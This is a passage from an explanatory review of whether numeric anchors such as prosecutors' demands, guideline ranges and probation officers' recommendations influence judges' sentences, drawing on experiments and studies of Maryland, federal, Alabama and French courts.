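Bahník accepts that participants may have remembered each number and distorted the scale again by recalling it. Even so, scale distortion looks unlikely to be the main cause of anchoring. The experiment also shows that openly random numbers can influence a large group of people, at least on a question about the height of a tower.

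Court evidence doesn't clearly favour either scale distortion or selective accessibility. In a passage quoted by Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, Bystranowski and colleagues argue that their legal meta-analysis counts against both. Giving participants an answer scale with fixed ends should have limited distortion, but it did not reduce the anchoring effect. Asking them to compare the case with the anchor should have brought more supporting facts to mind, but it did not significantly increase the effect.

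### Stopping when more accuracy isn't worth the time

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, agree that people adjust too little, but argue that stopping early can be a sensible use of limited time. In their resource-rational model, a person makes the number of adjustments, n, that keeps this total as low as possible:

total cost = expected cost of the error left after n adjustments + n × cost of one adjustment

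Each adjustment takes about the same time, but later ones remove less error. Suppose a judge with unlimited time would settle on a sentence 16 months below the prosecutor's demand, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance. Suppose also that the judge considers the time for one adjustment as bad as 1.5 months of error. The first three adjustments remove 8, 4 and 2 months of error, so they are worth making. A fourth would remove only 1 month, so the judge stops 2 months above that sentence. If the judge becomes busier and considers the time for an adjustment as bad as 3 months of error, the third is no longer worth making and the judge stops 4 months above it.

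The model therefore predicts that a hurried expert anchors more if the hurry makes time more valuable. It also predicts that an expert anchors less when mistakes have serious consequences, so a judge deciding a long prison sentence should adjust further from the anchor than a student guessing the length of a river.

Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchoring may not be a cognitive bias at all, but that depends on whose interests count. Adjusting less from the number saves the judge time, but the defendant serves any extra months that result. A judge who gave those months their full weight might still stop adjusting before removing all the error, but would stop later than one who thought only about the day's schedule. If the number carries no information, its remaining pull is still anchoring as defined earlier, whether or not removing it was worth the effort.

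To test the model, the researchers asked people online to predict when a commuter would get on a bus, using the timetable and examples of earlier departures. Participants could earn up to 100 points on each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, which left nothing to earn after a little over three seconds. In some rounds they lost points for errors. Before each prediction they said whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. Predictions were about two minutes later after a late anchor than after an early one.

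The table shows how far participants moved from the anchor toward the correct answer. The researchers analysed 43 of the 60 participants, excluding those who had misunderstood the task or left incomplete data.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost nothing | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Time cost points | 24.5% | 32.0% |

Charging participants for time reduced their average adjustment from 37.2 to 28.2 percent, and charging them for errors increased it. A similar experiment without a supplied anchor showed the same pattern.

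These results fit the model, but inattention could also explain them. The researchers measured adjustment by how closely a person's predictions followed the correct departure times. Someone who rushed and paid less attention to the timetable would score lower on this measure even if the anchor had no influence on them. A better test would compare the gap between predictions after early and late anchors, with and without a charge for time. Röseler and colleagues also doubt that such an unusual task measures the same thing as ordinary anchoring experiments.

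The evidence on incentives is also mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker anchoring with incentives, which fits the model, but incentives had little or no effect in the preregistered experiments reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*.

### Time limits

Lieder and colleagues charged participants for time but never set a deadline. Studies that did set one, several of which Röseler and colleagues review, have produced conflicting results. Yik and colleagues found stronger anchoring under time pressure when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, but only for high anchors. Zong and Guo found no such difference in consumers' price judgments. Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen flashed numbers too briefly for people to notice and reported that the numbers influenced price estimates only under time pressure, but a later study failed to reproduce this. None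 of these experiments was preregistered.

Röseler and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total:

| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Did people anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes, strongly |
| Mark the distance between two cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, they moved away from the anchor |
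| Choose between two counts of a letter in a grid | 60 | 1 second each, or no limit | No |
| Answer general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes, strongly |

The time limit did not significantly change anchoring in any of the studies. The pooled correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. The top of that interval corresponds to a small effect, a d of about 0.17. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the adjustment model is wrong, and they doubt that larger studies would change that conclusion.

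The pooled figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four studies were poor tests of haste. In the river study, people without a time limit took a median of 266 seconds and people with one took 124. But almost everyone in the first group answered all 30 questions, while most people in the second answered only 12 to 17. They therefore spent about 9 seconds per river without the limit and 7 to 10 seconds with it, so the timed group may hardly have worked faster. Their own reports fit this. They felt much more time pressure than the untimed group, but they were no more likely to agree that they had hurried, which was the check the researchers had planned to use.

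In the city study, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered estimates by about 56 km, the reverse of anchoring. The researchers suspect this happened because people marked their answers on the same line that displayed the anchor. Participants could click only during the last two seconds of each question, so everyone had to respond quickly, including those who had 22 seconds to think. The letter-counting study recruited 60 of a planned 100 people. Its results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, but it found no reliable anchoring effect that a time limit could strengthen.

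The general-knowledge study is much more informative. Participants saw an example answer, supposedly from another participant, and then estimated such things as the height of the tallest redwood and the top speed of a house cat. The time limit did make them faster, from an average of 9.9 seconds per question to 4.2. The example answers had a large effect on their estimates, but it was about the same with and without the limit. The study could reliably detect only a difference that explained at least about 2 percent of the variation in answers, so it might have missed a smaller one. The researchers excluded 52 people who failed to answer in time, and these may have been the people the limit affected most.

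These results suggest that if people do adjust, they don't move steadily in one direction until time runs out. Röseler and colleagues propose that people may instead alternate between moving away from the anchor and moving back toward it. A deadline would then interrupt them at different points and have no consistent effect on the average judgment.

*Biased calculations* (Smith and Windschitl, 2011) did find more anchoring under a tight time limit. Its experiments are missing from Röseler and colleagues' list of earlier tests. Students saw a number, the anchor, which the instructions described as random, and then a sum such as 728 + 136 + 545. They said whether the answer was larger or smaller than the anchor, and then gave their best answer. In the first study, with 72 students in the analysis, the sum stayed on the screen for either 4 or 15 seconds. The anchor had more influence at 4 seconds,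 but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). In the second, 32 students worked on harder sums with more extreme anchors, and the influence was significantly larger at 5 seconds than at 15 (p = .02).

The studies are small, and two p-values close to the usual threshold are not strong evidence. The sum disappeared after a few seconds, which limited how much of it students could work through while it was visible, but they could think for as long as they liked before typing an answer. Smith and Windschitl argue that students who couldn't finish the calculation had to estimate, and that the anchor had made similar numbers come to mind more easily.

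This may explain part of the conflict with Röseler and colleagues. Another six seconds can help someone adding three numbers get closer to the answer, but it does little for someone who doesn't know the height of the tallest redwood and has nothing more to look at. Sentencing is more like the sum, because the judge has a file to read and an unread page may contain the fact that matters.

A judge who has only skimmed the file should also give a sound recommendation more weight, because that judge will make larger errors without help. Some of the extra movement toward a probation officer's proposal on a busy day could therefore be reasonable. This doesn't justify the students' movement toward their anchors, which were random and deserved no weight however little time they had.

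Together, the experiments give little reason to think that a deadline strengthens anchoring just by leaving less time to think. There is weak evidence that a deadline strengthens anchoring when it stops people from using information that would have given them their own answer. Röseler and colleagues and Smith and Windschitl allowed only seconds per question, while judges usually have minutes or hours for a case, so these experiments can't show whether a heavy court workload has the same effect.

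### Divided attention

Cognitive load may work differently from time pressure, because people can try to think faster to meet a deadline but can't easily put aside something they have to remember while judging. If adjusting away from a number takes effort, a competing task should leave people closer to the number. Selective accessibility could again predict the opposite, because a distracted person may find fewer facts to support the anchor. But *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* describes adjustment as demanding and the priming of facts as relatively automatic, so the priming might continue despite the distraction.

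Epley and Gilovich (2006) reported that people adjusted less from a starting number while they were holding a string of eight letters in memory. The participants had thought of the starting numbers themselves. For example, when asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they started from its boiling point at sea level. The finding might not apply to recommendations, which come from somebody else.

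The preregistered metastudy found that cognitive load increased the effect of numbers supplied by the experimenter. It compared high anchors with low ones, according to *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper on the same experiments. It had 1,968 participants, more than twice as many as Röseler and colleagues' four studies of time limits combined. Its overall results fit insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility. However, the metastudy singles out two other factors, how extreme the anchor was and how much information it carried, as most important for future research.

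Röseler (2024) reports contrary evidence from three replications of earlier work on self-generated and supplied anchors, with 657 participants in total. Participants anchored as expected, but cognitive load made no detectable difference to the effect of either kind of anchor. Neither did warning participants about anchoring, nor their scores on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking.

The metastudy deserves more weight, because it was about three times as large and found an effect that the smaller replications could easily have missed. Divided attention therefore more likely than not strengthens the pull of a number that somebody else supplies, though probably not by much. The evidence for this effect is somewhat better than the evidence for an effect of time limits.

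### Mood, and the evidence on experts

The best support for the idea that careful thought can strengthen an anchor comes from research on mood. Sad people tend to process information more thoroughly than happy people, who rely more on shortcuts. *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger, 2000) reports that sad people anchored more than people in a neutral mood, whereas they should anchor less if anchoring came from laziness. Mussweiler and colleagues attribute this result to a more thorough search for facts that fit the anchor.

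Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, tested both moods on 163 people, who were either junior lawyers or students of subjects other than law. Participants read the German shoplifting case and then spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event in their own lives. They learned that the prosecutor wanted 3 or 9 months on probation and that the defence wanted 1 month, and then gave a sentence. The averages below are in months:

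| Participants | Mood | Sentence after demand for 3 | Sentence after demand for 9 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Sad | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.52 |
| Students | Happy | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.9 | 7.4 | 0.43 |
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.4 | 8.6 | 0.53 |

Sad students anchored and happy students did not, as selective accessibility predicts if happy people search less thoroughly. The lawyers anchored in both moods. Englich and Soder suggest that experts work through familiar material so efficiently that mood has little effect on how they think. Their second study, in which 120 students estimated either the height of the Brandenburg Gate or the rent of a student flat, was consistent with this.

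The evidence is thin, however, because each of the eight groups had only about 20 people, and the difference between lawyers and students in how mood affected anchoring was barely statistically significant. Happiness is also a poor substitute for haste. A happy person may think less about a case because everything seems fine, while a hurried person may want to think more but be unable to. The metastudy's finding on cognitive load also suggests that hindering careful thought usually makes anchoring worse.

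The study gives no evidence that shallower thinking protects lawyers from an anchor, since the happy lawyers had the highest anchoring index in the table. If lawyers' thinking does depend less on their state of mind, a deadline or a distraction might also change their anchoring less than it changes a student's. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less on it, which fits this possibility. But the junior lawyers faced neither a deadline nor a second task, and the participants in the experiments on time limits were mostly students and other volunteers answering questions outside any profession. The timed pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study are more like hurried experts, although the numbers they saw came from an AI system and were meant to help.

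## Do advisory guideline ranges change real sentences?

Mistaken recommendations in real cases, as explained earlier, offer a more realistic test of influence than arbitrary numbers do.

### Miscalculated ranges in Maryland

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found such mistakes in the records of Maryland's circuit courts. Maryland has separate guideline tables for drug, violent and property crimes. A prosecutor or probation agent usually fills in a worksheet for each case. They score the offence and the offender's record, find the cell where the two scores meet, and copy the lowest and highest recommended sentences onto the worksheet. Both lawyers should agree to the worksheet before it goes to the judge, who writes the sentence on it.

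Maryland judges could sentence outside the range without justifying it, and no higher court reviewed that choice. Fewer than half of their sentences fell inside the range. Legal pressure, which complicates the federal evidence, is therefore a poor explanation for any influence the range had in Maryland.

The researchers obtained 17,052 sentences from July 2001 to 2004, all of men aged 18 to 35 convicted on a single count. They recalculated each range from the details on the worksheet and compared the result with the range someone had entered. Interns checked the original paper form for every mismatch, and the researchers dropped the cases where the form was right and the database wrong. The director of the state's sentencing commission reviewed 100 of the remaining errors and disagreed about 11.

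About 10 percent of the worksheets, 1,714 in all, gave the judge the wrong range. In 1,588 of them, somebody had copied the wrong numbers from the table. Another 100 had the wrong score for the seriousness of the crime, and 26 had numbers added up incorrectly. Measured at the midpoint of the range, the median correct recommendation was 24 months, and the median error was 12 months when the range was too high and 10.7 months when it was too low. Few people seem to have noticed the errors. A Baltimore public defender recalled spotting about one bad worksheet a year, and said that the defence's copy, the bottom sheet of six, was often hard to read.

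To measure the effect of the errors, Bushway and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while others stay the same. They split each recommendation into the part that was correct and the part that was a mistake:

sentence in days = A × correct months + H × months added by mistake − L × months left out by mistake + other factors

The other factors included the court, the date, the defendant's age and race, the type of lawyer, and whether the defendant had made a plea bargain. A is the number of days by which the sentence rose with each correctly recommended month. H and L are the numbers of days that each mistaken month added or removed. Dividing H and L by 30.4, the average number of days in a month, gives the pass-through:

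| | Drug | Violent | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days per correct month (A) | 11.8 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Days per month added by mistake (H) | 6.1 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| Days per month left out by mistake (L) | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Pass-through when the range was too high | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Pass-through when the range was too low | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Worksheets too high / too low | 757 / 479 | 94 / 132 | 85 / 167 |

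Suppose the correct recommendation in a drug case is 24 months, but the person filling in the worksheet reads the wrong cell and enters a range with a midpoint of 36. The 12 extra months in the recommendation add an average of 12 × 6.1 = 73 days to the sentence, or about 2.4 months, a pass-through of 2.4 / 12 = 0.20. In a violent case, the same mistake would add about five months, and a 12-month mistake in the other direction would remove between eight and nine months.

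These figures are similar in size to the anchoring indices of 0.28 and 0.38 for Imhoff and Nickolaus's law students.

In drug cases, each month of a correct recommendation was associated with about twice as much change in the sentence as each month that came from a mistake. A correct recommendation of 60 months goes with a long sentence partly because the judge sees the number and partly because the crime is serious, which the judge would have noticed anyway. A mistaken month is unrelated to the crime, so it can affect the sentence only because the judge sees the number. The simplest reading is that about half of the link between recommendations and drug sentences is influence, and the rest is judges independently agreeing with the recommendation.

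But the same figures could arise if somebody caught half of the mistakes and the other half had their full effect. A version of the regression that lets the effect vary with the size of the error hints at this. In drug cases, the first month added by mistake lengthened the sentence by 12.0 days, as much as a correct month did, and each further month lengthened it by slightly less. We would expect this if courts noticed the biggest mistakes and trusted the rest. However, the decline was not statistically significant, and there was no decline for upward errors in violent cases.

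### Were the mistakes really accidents?

The method fails if the "mistakes" were deliberate. Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agree on a lesser charge in return for a longer sentence, and enter a higher range to fit that sentence. The sentence would then match the wrong range because both came from the same deal.

Bushway and colleagues first looked at where the errors occurred. Errors were rarer for common crimes, as would be expected if people learned the worksheet with practice. In drug cases, defence lawyers, who seldom completed the worksheet, made more errors than probation agents, and their ranges were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Prosecutors did not tend to enter ranges that were too high. A joint test found no significant differences between cases with and without errors (p = 0.22). The one worrying pattern was that drug cases settled by plea bargain were about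 two percentage points more likely to have a range that was too high.

In drug cases, each month mistakenly added to the guideline recommendation lengthened sentences by 4.3 days among plea bargains and 6.1 days overall. If plea deals explained the pattern described above, the errors should have had more effect in plea bargains than elsewhere.

The researchers also ran the analysis on fake errors. They picked 1,752 correct worksheets at random and treated an arbitrary part of each recommendation as a mistake. These fake errors should have had as much effect as correct months, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable. If the real errors had been disguised deals, everybody would have intended the entered range, so the errors should also have had full effect. In drug cases, they had only about half the effect of correct months.

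This argument doesn't work for violent cases in which the range was too low. In those cases, each month missing from the range shortened the sentence by 21.7 days, about as much as a correct month added (21.5 days), which is what a disguised deal would produce. But among violent cases settled by plea, a missing month removed only 13.9 days, so deals are an unlikely explanation.

The same result casts doubt on one of the study's best-known findings, that in violent cases judges follow mistakenly low ranges more readily than mistakenly high ones. Among plea bargains the difference almost disappears. A month added by mistake lengthened sentences by 14.2 days, and a month omitted by mistake shortened them by 13.9. The asymmetry therefore depends on the roughly 35 of 132 violent cases with low ranges that did not involve a plea bargain. For violent crime, a pass-through of 0.4 to 0.5 in both directions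 is probably a better guide than the 0.71 in the table.

### What the property cases and parole boards add

In property cases, mistakes had no detectable effect. The estimate for ranges that were too high rules out an effect above about 3 days a month, but the estimate for ranges that were too low is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of correct months.

Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges did not need the recommendation in property cases, because most had handled many thefts and burglaries in the lower courts. If so, that is encouraging, because familiarity would protect experts where general seniority did not in the experiments. But drug cases were by far the most common in the data, and mistakes in the recommendation did affect those sentences. The researchers also tested whether errors had less effect on crimes that a court saw more often, and the results were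 mixed. The property result is a reason to study familiarity further, but it doesn't establish that it protects judges.

The study also doesn't show whose judgment the wrong ranges affected. Lawyers use the worksheet in plea negotiations, and about 70 percent of the cases ended in a plea bargain, so a wrong range may have influenced a bargain that the judge then approved. The pass-through therefore describes the whole court, including the lawyers.

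Some of the influence is not bias, because the range was right nine times out of ten and it is sensible for a busy court to rely on a source with that record. But the scores that would have exposed most of the errors were on the same sheet as the range, and anyone with a copy of the table could have checked them in a minute or so. The Maryland evidence is very good evidence that recommendations change sentences, but much weaker evidence that judges give them too much weight.

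Some of the effect disappeared before prisoners were released. Bushway and colleagues had release data for 8,184 of the sentences and found no clear effect of the errors on time served in violent and property cases. In drug cases, each month added by mistake still meant about three more days in prison, compared with five for a correct month. The journal version of the study, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012), reaches the same conclusions about sentences. It also concludes that parole boards counteract the guidelines' remaining influence, which the 2011 paper had called a tentative finding. That conclusion fits the violent cases better than the drug cases.

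### The federal dispute

Federal guideline ranges have more legal force. They were mandatory until 2005. In *United States v. Booker*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this system violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the sentence beyond what the verdict or guilty plea allowed. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory, and it loosened them further in 2007. In *Gall*, it told appeal courts to defer to the sentencing judge even when the sentence was outside the range, and in *Kimbrough*, it allowed judges to leave the range because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

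The Court still expects the range to influence sentences. In *Peugh*, it described the guidelines as an anchor and wrote that federal procedure aims to make them "the lodestone of sentencing". As evidence, it cited Commission data in which sentences rise and fall with the ranges, and noted that since 2007 judges had gone outside the range without a request from the prosecution in less than a fifth of cases. Three years later, in *Molina-Martinez v. United States*, the Court applied this view to cases where the judge had used the wrong range. Hawkins (2016) reports the holding that appeal courts can't always demand further proof that the error mattered, even if the sentence also falls within the correct range. The Maryland results support the assumption that a wrong range often affects the sentence, though sentences there usually moved by less than half of the error.

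Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing*, argues that much of the range's influence is unintended. Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, notes that many federal judges had long complained that the guidelines were too harsh, yet sentences changed little after *Booker* freed judges to depart from them. In fiscal year 2011, judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 18.6 percent of cases and above it in 1.9 percent. Bennett thinks that judges learn the range early and anchor on it, and that they don't notice because people see biases in others more easily than in themselves. Bennett therefore wants judges to see the range later in the presentence report.

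The argument relies on the experiments described earlier, which show that judges can anchor. But a stable average is weak evidence that they anchor on the guidelines, because the legal rules still favoured the range and some judges may also have thought it was right.

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes Ryan Scott's 2010 study of ten judges in Boston. Before *Booker*, judges there sentenced below the guideline range in about 16 percent of cases. Afterwards, some continued at the same rate, while others did so in as many as 53 percent of cases. Scott doubts that anchoring, habit, laziness or fear of reversal explains why some judges' rates didn't change. He suggests that these judges either agree with the guidelines or follow them deliberately for institutional reasons, such as a belief that courts should treat similar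 defendants alike.

The judges split even though they all saw a range in every case, which suggests that anchoring doesn't fully determine their sentences. But it could still affect them. A judge who gives 50 months when the range starts at 70 might have given 40 without seeing the range. And a judge who anchors on a number may sincerely agree with it afterwards, as selective accessibility would predict.

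### What happened when the rules loosened

A better test is to compare sentences from before and after the range stopped being binding, since judges still saw it but no longer had to follow it. Sentences should have stayed as close to the range as before if anchoring alone had kept them there. If legal pressure had kept them there, judges' own views should have begun to influence sentences more, and the differences between judges should have grown.

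Yang matched more than 600,000 federal defendants from 2000 to 2009 with their judges. Courts assign many cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should receive similar defendants on average, and a lasting difference in their sentences must come from the judges. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

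This doubling is strong evidence that the guidelines' legal force had kept judges' sentences closer together. It doesn't show how much the range still influenced judges without that force, because no group of federal judges sentenced without a range in those years. If the range still anchored judges, their sentences would have differed even more without it.

Other evidence on disparity is less clear. A literature review by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes research that found "no evidence that Booker increased aggregate sentence disparity" and a small fall in disparity immediately after the decision. This may not conflict with Yang's result. Aggregate disparity includes differences between defendants as well as between judges, and Yang's figure of 5.3 months comes from the period after the two 2007 decisions, when judges had more freedom than *Booker* alone gave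 them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the mandatory guidelines of the 1980s reduced differences between judges. Yang cites a study by Anderson, Kling and Stith that found the expected difference in sentence length between two judges fell from 17 percent of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11 percent in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24 percent under them. But *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Lacasse and Payne that found the opposite, with judges accounting for 4 percent of the variation before the guidelines and 5 to 13 percent afterwards, depending on the court and the type of crime. One possible reason is that the guidelines bound judges but left prosecutors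 free to choose the charges.

### How often federal judges stay within the range

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives the latest complete figures, for fiscal year 2025. Of 66,036 sentences, 51.5 percent were within the range. Another 25 percent were below it with the prosecution's support, often because the defendant had helped investigators or pleaded guilty early. In the remaining 23 percent, judges sentenced outside the range without that support, a somewhat larger share than the Supreme Court reported in 2013.

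The share of sentences within the guideline range has moved up and down over the past decade, from 48.6 percent in 2016 to 51.4 percent in 2019, 41.9 percent in 2022 and 51.5 percent in 2025. The share depends heavily on the mix of cases, so the recent rise may not mean that judges are returning to the guidelines. In 2025, judges stayed within the range in 69.8 percent of immigration cases but only 29.0 percent of drug trafficking cases. Immigration cases made up 38 percent of the total. Without them, the share within the range was about 40 percent.

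Courts also differ widely. The share was 76.4 percent in the Western District of Texas and 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California. The Texas district has many more immigration cases, which explains part of the gap. But two New York districts under the same appeals court also differed, with 58.9 percent in the northern district and 24.9 percent in the one that includes Manhattan. Local habits and what prosecutors are willing to support probably matter too.

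These figures fit Scott's account fairly well, since they suggest that judges can sentence outside the range and often do. But they can't measure anchoring, because a judge who sentenced within the range might have done so without it, and one who sentenced outside it might still have moved toward it.

A 2010 Commission survey is similarly ambiguous. Yang reports that 75 percent of federal district judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one. This weakens Bennett's account of judges as stuck with a system they dislike. But a judge can like advisory guidelines for the freedom they give and still think many ranges are too high.

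Bennett and Scott are probably both partly right. Legal force mattered, because disparity grew when it weakened, and some judges have chosen to follow the guidelines. But Maryland shows that a range can also change sentences when judges may ignore it without giving a reason, so the federal range probably doesn't work only through the law. None of the federal evidence here measures that remaining influence. Measuring it would take a study like the Maryland one, using errors in calculating federal ranges.

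### What the recent amendments changed

The two-step procedure that began in November 2025 comes from amendments the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) sent to Congress that April. The amendments removed a middle step in which judges considered departures, which were reasons listed in the guidelines manual for sentencing outside the range. As the National Law Review explains, judges had increasingly skipped departures and relied on the statute instead.

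Judges still start with the range, and *The Federal Sentencing Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. If Bennett is right that learning the number early causes the problem, the amendments do not fix it.

A change in how sentences are classified makes the statistics harder to compare over time. Sentence reductions for defendants who pleaded guilty early used to count as departures from the guideline range. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026), this reduction is now an adjustment used to calculate the range, so many of these sentences will count as within it. Sentences with this reduction made up 6.1 percent of cases in fiscal year 2025, so the share within the range could rise from 51.5 to nearly 58 percent without any judge changing a sentence. Immigration cases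 made up 40.9 percent of the total in the first half of fiscal year 2026, according to the same report, and this would push the within-range share up further.

In fraud and theft cases, the guideline range depends on the amount of money lost, and the Commission's 2026 amendments raised the loss thresholds to allow for inflation. Mondaq's *The inflation adjustment 2026 sentencing amendments explained* gives the example of a $6,600 loss, which used to bring a higher range because it exceeded a $6,500 threshold. That threshold is now $9,000. According to PolicyRisk's *Sentencing Commission Refines Federal Punishment Rules for Clarity*, the Commission also deleted 26 factors that courts seldom used.

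The new thresholds could provide useful evidence because they lower the range for a theft of $6,600, which is as serious as it was a year earlier, apart from a little inflation. If sentences for such thefts fall and sentences just beyond the affected amounts do not, the range is the likely cause. Researchers would need to check that lawyers had not started to negotiate different loss figures. Even then, the result would reflect legal pressure and respect for the Commission's judgment as well as anchoring.

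### A voluntary range in Alabama

Alabama's sentencing ranges were advisory at first and gained legal force later, so researchers can compare the two. The state adopted its first guidelines in 2006, as voluntary ones for certain crimes. Judges had to complete a worksheet that produced a recommended sentence, but they could disregard the recommendation without penalty, and defendants generally could not appeal because a judge had done so. In 2013 the state made the guidelines presumptive for many non-violent crimes, so a judge needed a recognised aggravating or mitigating reason to depart from them.

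*The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019) analysed 221,934 sentences by 355 judges from 2002 to 2015. It compared the change in sentences for crimes the guidelines covered with the change for crimes they did not cover. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all sentences equally, such as a general shift toward leniency. Average sentences fell by about seven months after the voluntary guidelines took effect, and by almost two years when the guidelines became presumptive. Differences between judges also fell, most clearly under the presumptive guidelines.

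The seven-month drop is further evidence that a recommendation can change real sentences without legal backing. The larger drop in 2013 fits the federal evidence that guidelines have a good deal more effect when they have legal force. The two kinds of guideline also seem to have influenced different judges. The voluntary guidelines had their clearest effect on moderately severe judges, and the presumptive ones on the judges who had been harshest. If anchoring caused the effect of the voluntary guidelines, we might expect the harshest judges to have changed most, because their usual sentences were furthest from the recommendation. Perhaps they rejected the recommendation as far too lenient until the law required them to take it seriously.

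The study has weaknesses. The crimes the guidelines covered may have followed a different trend from the others for reasons unrelated to the guidelines, especially as the state was trying to reduce its prison population. Colquitt also chaired the commission that wrote the guidelines. And unlike the Maryland errors, the recommendations gave judges information, because the commission based them on past sentences in Alabama. A judge who had been unusually harsh without knowing it could learn that from them.

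### An official scale in France

Court records leave some doubt about whether the cases before and after a reform were alike. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same cases to 312 trainees at France's national school for judges. The trainees set child support after a divorce, so the results concern monthly payments in euros, not prison terms.

Each trainee decided 48 short cases, which gave the parents' incomes, the number of children, where the children lived, and what each parent proposed. About half of the trainees also had a simplified version of the justice ministry's official scale and were told they could choose whether to use it. The researchers used existing training groups instead of assigning individuals at random, but the trainees with and without the scale had similar backgrounds.

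The scale barely changed the overall average, which was €150.30 with it and €146.60 without it, but it moved the average in the direction of its recommendation in 46 of the 48 cases. In 26 cases, trainees without the scale set less than it recommended, and those with it set more than those without. In another 20, trainees without the scale set more than it recommended, and those with it set less than those without. These increases and decreases largely cancelled out. A recommendation can therefore have a lot of influence while the overall average stays stable, which is another reason to be careful with the argument that federal sentences changed little after *Booker*.

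The scale also made the trainees disagree less about the same case. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average decision, was about €32 without the scale and about €29 with it. Its square, the variance, fell by 22 percent, from an average of 1,048 to 817. The reduction was greatest when the parents' proposals were far apart, at €100 and €300. The law students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's sentencing study also disagreed more when the two sides' demands differed widely, so an official number may be most useful to a court when the parties' numbers are far apart.

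But disagreement fell in only 35 of the 48 cases, and in 9 of the others it rose significantly. The largest increases came when the father earned much more than the mother and she asked for only €150. French judges may not normally award more than a parent requests. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues suspected that when the scale gives an amount outside the parents' proposals, some judges follow the scale and others keep to the rule.

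## Do presentence reports and prosecutors' demands lead judges or follow them?

Guideline ranges come from a table that isn't tailored to individual judges, but probation officers and prosecutors often propose sentences to judges they know well and can learn how those judges usually sentence. When a sentence matches a proposal, the proposal may have influenced the judge, or the officer or prosecutor may have predicted what the judge would do anyway.

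This matters most in state courts, which sentenced 87 percent of the people in U.S. prisons (O'Leary 2024, *Supervising Sentencing*). Most states have no sentencing guidelines, so their judges have no official range to compare with a proposal. O'Leary examined almost 200 internal policy documents from probation and parole agencies. In nearly every state, these agencies' officers write the presentence report, which is often the judge's main source of information about the defendant.

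### How often judges and probation officers agree

Carter and Wilkins's figure of 94 percent agreement in federal courts covers only the cases in which an officer recommended probation. When officers recommended against it, judges still granted it in 1,518 of 7,691 cases, or 20 percent. Across both kinds of recommendation, judges and officers agreed 87 percent of the time. But there were only two options, so even officers and judges who picked at random, choosing probation as often as the real ones did, would have agreed in about half of the cases.

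Other courts had both higher and lower rates. Campbell, McCoy and Osigweh, in the journal Federal Probation (1990), studied a judicial district in Iowa and collected results from elsewhere. The table combines their figures with those of Carter and Wilkins:

| Court | Date | Cases | How often judges followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California superior courts | 1959–65 | Statewide | 96–97% for probation, 79–87% against it |
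| U.S. federal courts | 1964 | 14,559 | 94% for probation, 80% against it |
| Washington State | Published 1969 | 455 | 72% for probation, 27% for probation with jail |
| New Zealand | Published 1973 | 2,786 | 86% overall |
| Montreal | Published 1978 | 156 | 43% overall |
| Los Angeles County, incest and child molestation | Published 1978 | 317 | Over 95% for probation, about 80% against it |
| Southeastern Iowa | 1979–80 | 329 | 71% overall |
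| New Zealand | Published 1987 | 328 | 77% overall |

In Iowa, judges and probation officers disagreed most about people with earlier convictions. Officers recommended custody for 130 of them, and judges kept 57 (44 percent) out of custody. But when officers recommended probation for people with a record, judges agreed in 99 of 101 cases. Campbell and colleagues think plea agreements explain much of this. Many such agreements are meant to keep the defendant out of prison, and a judge has more reason than a probation officer to respect them.

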